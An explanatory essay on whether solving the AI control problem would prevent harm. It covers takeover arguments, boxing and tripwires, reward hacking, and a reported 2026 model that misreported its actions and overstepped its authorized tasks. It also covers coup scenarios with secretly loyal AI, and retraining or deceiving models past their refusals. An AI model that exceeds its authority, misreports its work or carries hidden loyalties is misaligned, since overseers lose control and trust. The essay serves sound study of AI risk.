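# Would solving the control problem be enough to prevent harm from highly capable AI?

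## What the control problem is and what solving it would settle

The control problem is how to ensure that a highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) system does what the people in charge of it intend and does not act against them. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) traces the worry behind it to the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might one day rule the world, and to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that people should expect intelligent machines to take control eventually. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the problem roughly its modern form in 1960, when he wrote that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot interfere with had better be quite sure it is the purpose they really want.

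Much of the literature since then concerns how to solve the control problem. Whether a solution would be enough to prevent harm is a separate and less settled question. If people could rely on highly capable systems to do as intended, some of the harms they fear from AI would disappear, but others might not. Telling these apart requires defining some terms first, because writers use "control", "alignment" and "solved" in several ways, and a good part of the disagreement depends on which meanings they have in mind.

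### Bostrom's two agency problems

The usual definition of the control problem comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a mind far better than any human mind at nearly every kind of thinking that matters. He asks how the sponsor of a project to build one can ensure that the project produces "a superintelligence that would realize the sponsor's goals". Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, quotes this wording and accepts it as technically correct, but complains that it makes a solution sound merely nice to have.

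Bostrom based the definition on the principal-agent problem from economics. A principal wants a task done, and an agent does it on the principal's behalf. The problem arises when the two have different interests and the agent knows things that the principal does not. John Danaher, who summarised Bostrom's chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), gives the example of a buyer who hires an agent to find a house. The agent mainly wants the fee and will not have to live in the house, and the buyer cannot tell how many houses the agent looked at or how hard the agent bargained.

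According to Bostrom, any project to build a superintelligence contains two such problems. The first is between the sponsor, perhaps an investor or a government, and the engineers it hires. This can be handled with ordinary management methods, such as background checks and supervision by several independent monitors. Bostrom reserves the name "control problem" for the second, which is between the people who run the project and the machine itself. He thinks it needs new techniques because the normal way of building trust breaks down. An employer watches how a new employee behaves and gradually extends responsibility, but a machine capable of strategic planning might behave well only while someone was watching. Good conduct under observation therefore proves little, which is why *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, moves straight on to other methods.

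Both of these relationships are about serving the sponsor. A project could have loyal engineers and a loyal machine even if no one had asked whether the sponsor's goals were good, or how they would harm people outside the project. Bostrom allowed the sponsor to be anything from a single individual to all of humanity, and those cases are very different.

The framework also applies well below superintelligence. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses the economics of principal-agent problems and the common law of agency to analyse today's AI agents, which can navigate the internet and carry out many online tasks with limited human involvement. Some economists doubt that the problem is as bad with machines as Bostrom feared. They measure what a principal loses through an unfaithful agent as "agency rents", and *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* sets out Robin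 Hanson's view that research on these rents is strong evidence against losses as extreme as some AI scenarios imply. Hanson's view is about how much harm an unsolved control problem would do, not about what harm would remain once it was solved.

### From loss of control to catastrophe

Vold and Harris noticed that writers rarely set out the argument that an uncontrolled system could threaten humanity, and so they reconstructed it themselves. P marks a premise and C a conclusion:

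- P1. It is possible to build an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage over every other form of intelligence.
- P2. People may be unable to control a system that has such an advantage over them.
- C1. So it is possible to build an AI system that people cannot control.
- P3. A system's level of intelligence is logically independent of its goals.
- C2. So it is possible to build an AI system that people cannot control and whose goals conflict with human values.
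- P4. AI systems are likely to converge on certain intermediate goals that are bad for human beings.
- C3. So it is possible to build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence.

Vold and Harris use "decisive strategic advantage" to mean abilities well above the human level in the domains that matter. This is a weaker condition than Bostrom's, which requires an advantage large enough for world domination. P3 rests on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, and P4 rests on his instrumental convergence thesis. The standard example of instrumental convergence is the acquisition of resources. A system with almost any goal can pursue it better with more matter and energy, including those that people need to live.

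All three conclusions are about what is possible, and Vold and Harris judge the risk very improbable. Others put the probability higher. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report little consensus. They cite a few pessimists who treat human extinction as the default outcome of advanced AI, and Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that an AI catastrophe is more than 10 percent likely by 2070.

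If people can control systems more capable than themselves, P2 is false and the later steps in the argument no longer follow. But Vold and Harris treat this argument as only one of several. They borrow a division of AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways that nobody intended; structural risks, in which the technology changes the political or military environment; and misuse. The control problem falls under accidents. Vold and Harris discuss structural risks and misuse in separate sections, with arguments that do not need P2. Bales and colleagues similarly leave human error and malicious misuse out of their review, but add that they do not mean to suggest that such risks are smaller.

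### Intentions, values and restraints

A system has intent alignment when it tries to do what its principal wants, whether or not what the principal wants is good. Bales and colleagues describe alignment in much the same way, as ruling out behaviour "contrary to designers' intentions", and they give two examples of how training can fail to produce it. In one, the designers rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it steered the boat in circles to collect points instead of trying to win. In the other, a system learned to pick up shields in places where monsters attacked it, and kept collecting them in places without monsters, where doing so was a waste of effort. Nobody wanted either result, so we can recognise both as failures without settling any moral question.

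This definition requires only that a system try to do what its principal wants, so a system can meet it and still blunder, for instance through ignorance. Solving the control problem therefore takes slightly more than intent alignment, because the system must actually do what its principal intends. It is also somewhat unclear whose intentions count. Bostrom refers to the sponsor and Bales and colleagues to the designers, but a commercial assistant also takes instructions from its users, and these people may want different things.

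Value alignment is the broader property of acting on values that are good, or that people in general would endorse. Alan Chan's *Alignment is not enough* also separates the two notions, calling the narrower one "value-free" and the broader one "strong alignment", which it defines as doing what humans collectively value, or would value if they were more enlightened. Vold and Harris give several reasons why value alignment is hard. People disagree about values and are often confused about their own. They also misstate what they want, like King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold but didn't mean to include his food. Human values are also imperfect, so a machine that faithfully adopted them might amplify human failings or freeze moral progress.

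Only the Midas difficulty is plainly a matter of control. A system that serves its principal's real intentions would not turn Midas's breakfast to gold. But the same system could also serve a cruel or short-sighted principal, and it could obey one person even if people disagree about values. Value alignment, in turn, does not necessarily include control. Rudnick imagines a superintelligence that concludes that the most ethical course is to release a gas which blocks every human feeling except happiness. If that view were somehow correct, the machine would be acting on good values but against the wishes of nearly everyone, presumably including its makers.

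Bostrom distinguishes methods that shape what a system aims at from methods that restrain what it can do. The restraining methods include confining a system so that it has few channels to the outside world ("boxing"), reducing its abilities ("stunting"), shutting it down when it crosses a preset line ("tripwires"), and creating incentives that make cooperation its best strategy. All of these could work, at least for a while, on a system whose aims are bad. But *Superintelligence 13* points out that several of them may only stall a superintelligence without giving anyone a safe way to use its full abilities, so a less careful developer's unconstrained system can overtake the restrained one. The guide allows that this may be too pessimistic, because a restrained system might still do nearly as much useful work as a willing one, or help its makers reach a more stable situation. Restraint on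 its own secures only one of the two halves of the control problem's definition, that the system does not act against the principal.

The problem was still unsolved in late 2026. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not always accurately disclose what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026). On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although no particular incident prompted the decision (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

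### What it would mean to have solved it

"Solving the control problem" may mean that a method exists, that the method is affordable, or that everyone who builds highly capable systems uses it. A method could easily exist without being affordable, or be affordable without every developer using it.

Chan describes two forms that a method for solving the control problem might take. It might work for any model, however capable, with no trade-off between what the model can do and how well it is aligned. Or it might have a ceiling, so that developers can vouch for a model only as long as it cannot do certain things and they have measures to ensure that it can't. Chan thinks the method with a ceiling is more plausible, given the state of research. Control might also turn out to be more a matter of good workmanship than of discovery. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, takes something like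 this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or obliged to hold it back when something looks wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment and objects that Amodei asserts more than he argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If control is a matter of workmanship, the existence of a method guarantees rather little, because the result depends on how well each developer applies it each time.

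It would also be hard to know that a method worked. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) points out that a test measures behaviour in the situations that the evaluators chose, so passing it does not show that a system will respect its limits elsewhere. The article also relays a report by the news site Axios in which employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described some unreleased models as more capable and harder to control.

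How practical a control method is depends on what a developer gives up by using it. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice at OpenAI between a model that persists when a task becomes difficult and one that reliably stays within its authority. Developers can also lose time. Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial", arguing that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Vold and Harris cite a similar argument by Bostrom. If developers can install a control mechanism only late in development, the leading team must stop to install it, and in a close race it would probably lose its lead to a competitor who did not stop.

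Some developers might not use even a cheap method. Chan points out that a company could publish its alignment solution and still have no assurance that competitors would adopt it. If the solution had a capability ceiling, each competitor would have a commercial reason to exceed it, and an improved solution might contain a flaw that people rushing to profit would miss.

When someone claims that harm would remain after the control problem is solved, it is fair to ask which of these conditions they assume have been met. If a developer skips an expensive method and causes an accident, that shows that having a method is not enough. A defender of control can reasonably reply that in that case the problem had not really been solved. The claim is much harder to rebut if the harm would happen even if every developer used the method.

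### Onus and its certificate

Chan isolates the question with a thought experiment. A technology company called Onus announces that it has an aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI). Chan defines AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable computer task about as well as a human or better. Onus can guarantee, as far as anyone can, that the system will do as Onus intends and will have no strange or harmful side effects that Onus would not expect. The guarantee rests on some combination of mathematical proofs, extensive testing, limits on the system's abilities, and interpretability (techniques for examining a model's internal workings).

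Chan uses the story to ask who should hold such a system, and argues that Onus should not hold it for long. The story can also be used to test any proposed harm from AI, by assuming the certificate and asking whether the harm would still occur.

Vold and Harris repeat an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which passing the test would prevent a harm. Someone asks a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and it develops a catalyst that does so but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. That person did not intend to suffocate anybody, so a certified system would not do this. But if a terrorist group got hold of a certified system and used it to make a biological weapon, one of the possibilities that worry Chan, the system would be doing what its new principals intend. Certification would not prevent this harm because it does not change their intentions.

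Other cases are less clear. Suppose many companies each use a certified system exactly as they intend, but the combined effect is one that none of them wanted or foresaw. Whether the certificate rules this out depends on how we read Chan's clause about unexpected side effects. On a very broad reading, the clause covers every consequence, however remote, and Onus would need a nearly perfect forecast of the world, including what its competitors will do. On a narrower reading, it covers the system's own conduct and the direct results. The narrower reading is closer to what proofs and testing could establish. It is also more useful, because the broad reading assumes much of the answer. To be fair to those who think control is nearly sufficient, we should also assume that every highly capable system has a certificate, not only the one at Onus.

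Rudnick thinks that controlling a superintelligence is logically impossible, which would mean that no one could ever issue a certificate like this for one. He argues that a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than all humans, and that whoever can limit what it does must be at least as intelligent as it is, so anything a human could control would not be a superintelligence. The second premise is doubtful. Rudnick himself mentions the fungus *Ophiocordyceps*, which takes control of ants although it is less intelligent than they are. He responds by restricting the premise to superintelligences, which avoids the counterexample but gives up the general rule that made the premise plausible. If he were right all the same, there would be no point in asking what happens after someone solves the control problem for a superintelligence, but the question would still be worth asking about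 Onus, whose system need only match a human at computer work.

### Sufficient for what?

By definition, control prevents AI systems from acting against their principals. Nobody disputes this, but it is easy to confuse it with the disputed claim that control would be enough to prevent harm from highly capable AI.

A more ambitious claim is that control prevents existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Rudnick rejects this claim before turning to his main argument, calling a solution to the control problem necessary but not sufficient for reducing the existential risk from superintelligence. The most ambitious claim is that control prevents serious societal harm of any kind, including damage far short of catastrophe from which societies could recover. Chan addresses a claim of roughly this breadth when he argues that alignment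 is necessary but not enough "for AI to go well".

Showing that full control is compatible with existential catastrophe would refute both disputed claims, because such a catastrophe would also be a serious societal harm. Evidence of lesser harms refutes only the claim about societal harm. Someone who cares mainly about human survival could accept all of that evidence and still regard the control problem as the one that matters.

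The case against sufficiency is short enough to state as an explicit argument:

1. To control an AI system is to ensure that it serves its principal's intentions.
2. Some serious harms come from uses of AI that principals intend, or from the combined effects of many such uses.
3. Control does not by itself supply the means to prevent these harms.
4. Therefore, control is not sufficient to prevent serious harm from AI.

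The conclusion seems to follow from the premises, but it is modest. A single serious harm that occurred despite the certificate would be enough to establish it, and it doesn't show how much harm would remain. Someone could accept the whole argument and still believe that control would remove nine tenths of the danger. Extending the argument to existential catastrophe would also require replacing "serious harms" in premise 2 with "existential catastrophes", and examples from ordinary life would not support that stronger premise.

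Each premise is open to an objection. A critic can say that premise 1 defines control too narrowly, because control would be enough to prevent harm if the definition were broad enough to include the interests of everyone a system affects.

A critic of premise 2 can say that these harms come from human beings and their institutions and would need the same remedies if AI did not exist. The critic can also say that the premise underrates what good service involves, because principals often do not want the bad effects of what they ask for, and a capable system that served their real intentions would warn them. Chan considers a version of this second objection, in which the people at Onus could at any point ask their AGI which actions would be bad for most of humanity. The objection is stronger when principals do not know about the bad effects than when they know and do not mind.

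One objection to Premise 3 is that controlled AI could work out how to fix whatever control leaves undone. Much then depends on what "by itself" means. Onus might have a machine that could design an excellent remedy, but somebody would still have to ask for it, and other people would have to accept it. A defender of control will count those steps as part of what control makes possible, while a critic will count them as further conditions that control doesn't settle.

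## Obedient systems in the hands of people with harmful aims

The argument that solving the control problem would not be enough depends on there being serious harms that principals intend. The clearest examples are those in which the principal wants the harm itself. Intent alignment does not restrict what a principal may want. An intent-aligned system would help a principal empty strangers' bank accounts just as it would help one cure a disease, and the better its makers have solved the control problem, the more dependably it would help with the theft.

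A fraudster cannot rely on an uncontrolled AI system, which may stray from its task or reveal things it shouldn't, and he may decide that using it is not worth the risk. Control makes the system reliable for him, just as it does for a hospital, so research on control helps some bad actors along with everyone else.

AISafety.info, an introductory website that focuses mainly on loss of control, gives designing biological weapons and attacking computer systems as examples of misuse. Both now require complicated research, which sufficiently powerful AI might reduce to something like pressing a button.

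How much harm a person can do depends on the help available, and people with harmful aims have usually had trouble finding it. They lacked the skills, or needed accomplices who might refuse or give them away. An obedient AI could provide that help. The aim would still come from a person, as those who blame people rather than AI for such harms point out. But measures against attacks that work while few people can carry one out may fail once many can, even if nobody's aims have become any worse.

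### How well AI persuades on someone's behalf

Persuasion is one kind of help that researchers have measured in some detail. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, registered its plans in advance.

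In the first experiment, each participant rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for about fourteen minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement 8.3 percentage points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems raised it another 4.6 points. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters' improvement was too small to distinguish from chance,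 and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

In the last experiment, the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 professional canvassers to persuade participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased giving by about 7 pence a person and the AI by about 21 pence.

Most of the AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produces. In political conversations, the AI produced replies of 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones.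 Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. These findings about claims are correlational, but they suggest that a persuader who does not care about accuracy loses little persuasive power by making false claims.

These results do not show that a campaign with good AI could swing an election. The participants were online volunteers who had agreed to a fairly long conversation, which few voters will do. The effect also faded. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, although the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later. However, some harmful uses, such as fraud, do not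 need a lasting effect, because the victim only has to believe the lie until the money is transferred.

### Who counts as the principal

In these experiments, the systems did what the researchers told them to do, which was to persuade people. The systems served the researchers rather than the participants typing to them, whom we would normally call the users. The participants had little reason to object, since they had volunteered and lost at most a pound to a children's charity. The same arrangement is more objectionable in real influence campaigns. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public.

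When a customer uses a company's model for covert political influence, which the company's terms forbid, whether control has failed depends on which of them is the model's principal. If it is the company, the model acted against its principal's intentions, and solving the control problem would have prevented this. If it is the customer, the model did as it should, and a solution would only have made it more effective at influencing voters. A voter chatting with the model might say, with some justification, that it ought to serve them, but that is a demand for social alignment, which means serving the interests of everyone a system affects, and solving the control problem does not guarantee that.

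Defenders of control have good reason to define a controlled system as one that does what its developer wants. Under that definition, much of what people call misuse is part of the control problem, so it is wrong to list it as a harm that would remain after the problem is solved. But the definition also means that control protects everyone else only to the extent that the developer's aims are good.

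Some cases are hard to classify even when the developer is the principal. Suppose a developer wants its model to help test the security of computer networks but refuse to break into them. An intruder falsely tells the model that he works for a security firm and has the network owner's permission. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought on how small groups might use AI to seize power, explains why such a lie could work. People must find a vulnerability before they can patch it, so attack and defence begin with the same steps. By default, an AI system also has much less context than a human and is easier to fool. The model may therefore help the intruder while trying to follow the developer's policy. Strictly speaking, this is a failure of control, because the model did not do what the developer intended. But by that standard, solving the control problem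 requires a system that can detect every lie, which is far more than Onus, the company in Chan's thought experiment, could certify.

### Refusing harmful requests

A defender of control can answer that developers should build systems that refuse to help people with harmful aims. This answer is good but incomplete. Reliable refusal is itself an achievement of control, since the system has to keep to the developer's intentions while a customer tries to persuade it otherwise. Forethought describes how AI companies already train models to refuse harmful requests and monitor how people use them. It recommends that companies also keep records for later review, because some misuse becomes visible only over many sessions. It adds that models are currently hard to defend against determined attempts to get round their safeguards. But solving the control problem would presumably solve that too, so we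 can grant that nobody who openly asks a careful developer's model for a biological weapon will get one.

The answer assumes that the developer keeps control of the system. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer watching, and can train it further. Forethought warns that staff at AI companies, who routinely do this sort of training in their research, could produce a model that acts against its original rules. An outsider with the weights could do the same, with no colleagues to notice. If the retraining works, the outsider is in effect the new principal, and if the method of control is good, the model will obey him as dependably as it obeyed its developer. Someone who stole the weights could end up in the same position, and *Alignment is not enough* predicts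 that Onus would face cyberattacks at the very least.

For a published model to keep refusing, it would need safeguards that no one could train away. Such safeguards are in some ways the opposite of obedience, because they prevent whoever has the model from making it do what they want.

Refusal also gives no protection against whoever decides what the system refuses. Hackenburg and colleagues consider a contest in which both sides can buy the same persuasive AI. Its supplier could still tilt the result by choosing which positions the model will argue for. If the model then refused to argue for one side, it would be doing what its supplier intended, and equal access would not have helped. A government that builds its own systems, or can give orders to the companies that do, has similar control over what those systems refuse, and it also has military force.

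### Whether a company has the right to hold an AGI

Most people would agree that a terrorist group should not have an AGI. Chan argues that a respectable company such as Onus should not have sole control of one either, even if the system is perfectly aligned. An AGI could change the long-term course of humanity, and decisions of that size need some authority from the people they affect. Onus answers to shareholders, whom nobody elected to represent humanity. It should therefore keep control only until a body with more democratic legitimacy can take over.

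Chan regards the loss of collective decision-making as an injustice in itself, so the argument does not depend on anyone at Onus being wicked or on any particular bad result. A reader who cares only about results may not be persuaded. If Onus used its system to cure diseases and harmed no one, such a reader would find "they had no mandate" a weak objection.

Chan also makes an argument about results, starting from the claim that people who run companies tend to rise by pursuing a narrow set of interests single-mindedly, which prepares them poorly to use great power with restraint. In Chan's story, the head of Onus asks the AGI for treatments for the hundred deadliest diseases and gets them, but slow-moving institutions stand in the way of their use. So he has the AGI plan changes to the health system, which involve a few minor threats to officials. The plan works. He then decides that inequality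 is a major cause of ill health, goes into politics, gets a preferred candidate into the executive, and sets up new global institutions to his own design during an international crisis.

This scenario is not a very strong prediction, because every step needs a new decision and a different person might stop after the vaccines. It does illustrate the harm that remains possible even when a system is under control, because the certificate remains valid throughout. The system never does anything its principal does not intend, and it never gets in his way.

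One possible safeguard is for Onus to build a system that is an expert in moral questions and consult it before each step. Chan replies that a person who remade the world on such advice would still be acting alone and thwarting democracy, though the change would be more legitimate if the system talked to everyone and convinced them. Chan also doubts that companies would build such a system, since they have tended to make chatbots that avoid taking sides on contested moral questions. The first reply depends on treating democracy as valuable in itself. The second is a guess about how companies will behave, and Chan accepts that evidence could prove it wrong.

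Onus may not be able to keep the system anyway. Chan expects governments, rival companies and terrorist groups to try to take control of it, and thinks the US government could seize it on national security grounds. A competitor might have its own AGI within months. Whoever moved fastest could then decide who controls the technology, without any deliberation. Chan would worry less about urgency if one company had a lead of several years, or long enough to set up a more legitimate body.

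### The people a ruler needs

Elected governments have a better claim than Onus to act for others, but an obedient AGI would strain them too, because liberal democracy depends on officeholders being unable to ignore everyone else. An AGI that could outdo human experts in research, strategy and weapons design would give great power to whoever it obeyed. A legislature could restrict access to elected leaders and set a date for them to hand it over. If a leader ignored these rules, an intent-aligned system would not resist, and other people would have to enforce them against a leader whom the AGI was helping.

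A well-intentioned first leader would not remove the risk of abuse, because leaders change and so do their intentions. Bostrom distinguishes the risks of moving from one state of affairs to another from the risks of staying in one. Loss of control is mainly a risk of the first kind, because it falls once people know how to build controllable systems and do so. The risk that someone abuses an obedient system lasts as long as such systems exist. If the chance of a catastrophic abuse were 1 percent each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one in a century would be 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 percent. If safeguards cut the yearly chance to 0.1 percent, it would be about 10 percent. Both yearly rates are invented for illustration. Abuse is almost certain to happen eventually if the yearly risk stays above some level, but institutions that learn from experience might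 keep lowering it.

Forethought explains how obedient AI could undo the ordinary protections against a seizure of power. Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight for them and officials to carry out their policies, and both can refuse. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, the US attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than obey President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. Soldiers have often refused to help with coups, and whistleblowers make it harder for companies to hide wrongdoing. Even an autocrat has to keep the support of key groups such as the army.

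A ruler can sometimes get around refusals, as Nixon did when he found a third official who did as he asked. But each search for someone willing carries a risk, and Forethought argues that AI could remove this risk by doing the work of the people who might refuse. In one of its scenarios, an army buys robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The builders train them to follow both the law and the head of state without saying clearly which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out his illegal orders. Replacing civil servants with AI would likewise remove people who might leak or resist. After a coup, strikes would lose much of their force because the new ruler could replace the strikers, and in time he could replace his own supporters as well.

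The loyalty might also be secret. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a chief executive has replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation does the same to its successors, and eventually the army buys systems that pass every test and later stage a coup. Whether this would be a failure of control again depends on the principal. It would be an almost complete failure for the army, which believes the systems are its own, even though they would have worked perfectly for the chief executive through several generations. In April 2025, Forethought thought it would be hard to put such a loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, because the work would take many skilled people.

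A small group could also attempt a coup even if the army and civil service did not use AI, provided it alone had access to the most capable systems. Forethought suggests that such a group might break into an army's computer systems, or secretly design and build weapons by using machines for work that once required thousands of people who could have exposed the plan. It might not need many weapons, since some past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

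There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but coups have been rare in stable democracies. The claim that AI would make them more likely there rests on scenarios, since nobody has tried a coup that relies on AI. Forethought acknowledges that its scenarios need systems far more capable than those of 2025, and that some also need governments and armies to hand over work to such systems. Still, if coups fail partly because people refuse to take part, then replacing those people with machines that do not refuse makes coups easier. To reject this argument, one would have to hold that human refusal never mattered much, or that armies will keep humans in the relevant roles.

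Forethought points out that people could stage an AI-enabled coup without solving the control problem, using systems that only seemed aligned, and might succeed for a while until the systems took power for themselves. Solving the problem could make the coup last. A ruler whose AI systems really did obey him would not need to fear his own forces, and Forethought thinks he could use them to pursue his goals indefinitely. If his country also had a large enough lead in AI to dominate the others, the result could be an existential catastrophe even though every system did what its principal intended. This possibility therefore counts even against the more modest claim that control prevents existential catastrophe. But it depends on many conditions all holding, so this part of the case is much less secure than the claim that controlled AI could help a criminal.

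### Systems that follow the law

Developers could build AI systems that refuse to help people cause harm. Forethought recommends training them to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone stage a coup, get around a company's security, or insert secret loyalties into AI systems. It also wants developers to write such rules into model specs, documents that describe how a model should behave, and to publish them as far as security allows.

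A law-following system will sometimes act against the wishes of the person giving it orders, so it is not simply intent-aligned. We could still call it intent-aligned by treating the developer, or the legislature, as the real principal. Either way, solving the control problem makes a system follow whatever priorities its makers choose, and somebody still has to put the law above the president. The makers do need control, though, because a rule is of little use if the system does not reliably follow it.

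The remedy depends on the law being clear, and coups tend to create situations where it isn't. Two authorities may each claim to be acting legally, and the AI may lack the context to judge between them. A military leader could use AI to prepare a plausible legal argument for each order. The law might also have gaps. Forethought gives the example of secret loyalties, which could enable a coup without being illegal. And a ruler who controlled the legislature could change the law first, and a law-following system would then help him.

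Someone must also decide what the rules mean. A developer could train systems to follow the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, but the writers would then hold great power, and they might have intentions that no other reader would guess. Training systems to defer to a committee would allow the committee to stage a coup. Forethought compares this with a supreme court. If a court baselessly claimed the powers of the executive and the legislature, the army would be unlikely to support it, so the court's power is limited partly by people's willingness to disregard absurd rulings. Systems that always deferred would remove that limit. Systems could instead interpret the rules themselves, but they might then act on a loophole that nobody foresaw. Forethought does not choose between these options. Its firmest advice is to test systems and rules against a very large number of strange cases and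 keep the principles that fail catastrophically least often.

Armies may not want machines that can refuse unlawful orders. The military AI systems of 2025 were designed to follow instructions and leave legal responsibility with human operators. A commander might reasonably hesitate to use a weapon that could reject an order as unlawful during a battle. One simpler rule Forethought suggests considering is that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. The human army would then have to handle any domestic uprising by humans. Soldiers could still refuse, but their refusal would matter only if the country kept enough soldiers.

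A developer can also publish one set of rules and train its model to follow another. Forethought therefore wants independent auditors to look for hidden loyalties, ideally with access to the model's internals, training data and code. The auditors would need to understand the techniques nearly as well as the company they were examining. If one company were far ahead of the rest, there might be nobody outside it with that knowledge.

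Developers could go further and build an AGI that was not intent-aligned with anybody. It would have its own fixed commitments, such as respect for human rights, and would resist any individual who tried to take it over, somewhat as an independent court resists a government. This would directly address the problem of the disloyal leader. But the developers would have to get the commitments right, because a system that resists capture may also resist correction. Anyone who thinks loss of control is the greater danger will think this risk outweighs the benefit.

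### Sharing control

Control could instead be divided among several parties so that none could misuse the system alone. Chan sketches an "AGI security council" that would include the major powers, perhaps beginning with the United States and China. The council would keep the AGI on highly secure servers, give each member part of a secret key, and use the system only for purposes all members agreed on. Chan expects them to approve cancer research but is less hopeful about military uses.

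Requiring unanimity protects well against a coup by one member but not against harm to people whom no member represents, since a council could agree on something that benefited all its members at others' expense. Chan concedes that what states do abroad often differs from what their citizens want, and offers the council only as an improvement on Onus. The scheme also depends on powerful states joining and on no one else having a comparable system. If a rival company is a few months behind, the council must persuade or compel it to stop, which would be very difficult and might itself be undemocratic. Chan concludes that planning has to begin before anyone has an AGI, because building such an institution takes longer than a company's lead is likely to last.

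Forethought prefers to divide control within existing institutions. Different officers could command different groups of autonomous weapons, or using a large group could require approval from several officials. Armies could buy from several suppliers, so that one disloyal supplier could not carry out a coup alone. This works only if the suppliers are independent. If they all use one company's AI to design their weapons, that company could compromise every one of them. Dividing control also assumes that the parties are roughly equal in capability and do not conspire.

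Sharing an ability gives more actors the chance to misuse it. The measures that best protect people from a tyrant expose them to terrorists, and vice versa. Publishing a model's weights is the extreme case, since it ends both exclusive access and any reliable refusal of harmful requests. Forethought thinks the right amount of sharing depends on the ability. It would share skill in political strategy widely, in public where possible. It would give strong hacking abilities first to those who defend critical systems, and would put weapons research under the oversight of several government bodies without sharing the results. In its view, the worst arrangement is for one actor alone to have a dangerous ability. It therefore opposes merging AI development into one national project unless other risks make that necessary, although it accepts that a merger might reduce racing and improve security.

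A leader who wants to seize power will try to remove the safeguards first. Forethought accepts this but offers several reasons for hope. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's contract terms on its own. Many people who would seize power given an easy opportunity would not work for years to get it, so removing those opportunities may prevent most attempts. Leaders have also sometimes limited their own power, as when George Washington and most of his successors chose not to seek a third term. And as long as no one knows who will be in a position to seize power, everyone has a reason to make it difficult. This last reason weakens as the technology advances, because a company or government with a clear lead can guess that it will be in that position. Forethought therefore wants the rules in place before AI systems can meaningfully help with a coup.

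## Harm without bad intent or malfunction

Harm can happen without anyone choosing it, unlike the harm a fraudster or would-be dictator does with AI. Thousands of drivers can fill a city with smog even though none of them wants smog and every engine works as it should. The second premise of the case against sufficiency covers this kind of harm, because it includes the combined effects of many uses of AI as well as uses that are harmful in themselves. If controlled AI can cause harm this way, even a world without criminals or tyrants would need something besides control to prevent it.

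### Accidents, misuse and structure

Writers on AI policy have often divided the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division leaves out a great deal. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, when either a person misused the technology or a system went wrong. Technology can also contribute much earlier, by changing the situation in which people make decisions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called the study of such effects the structural perspective.

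One of their examples is Europe's railways, which on a well-known account helped to cause the First World War. Armies mobilised by train, and because the timetables interlocked, a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This made waiting dangerous even for a government that only wanted to defend itself. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. But if the account is right, the railways contributed to the war even though they ran as their operators wanted and nobody misused them.

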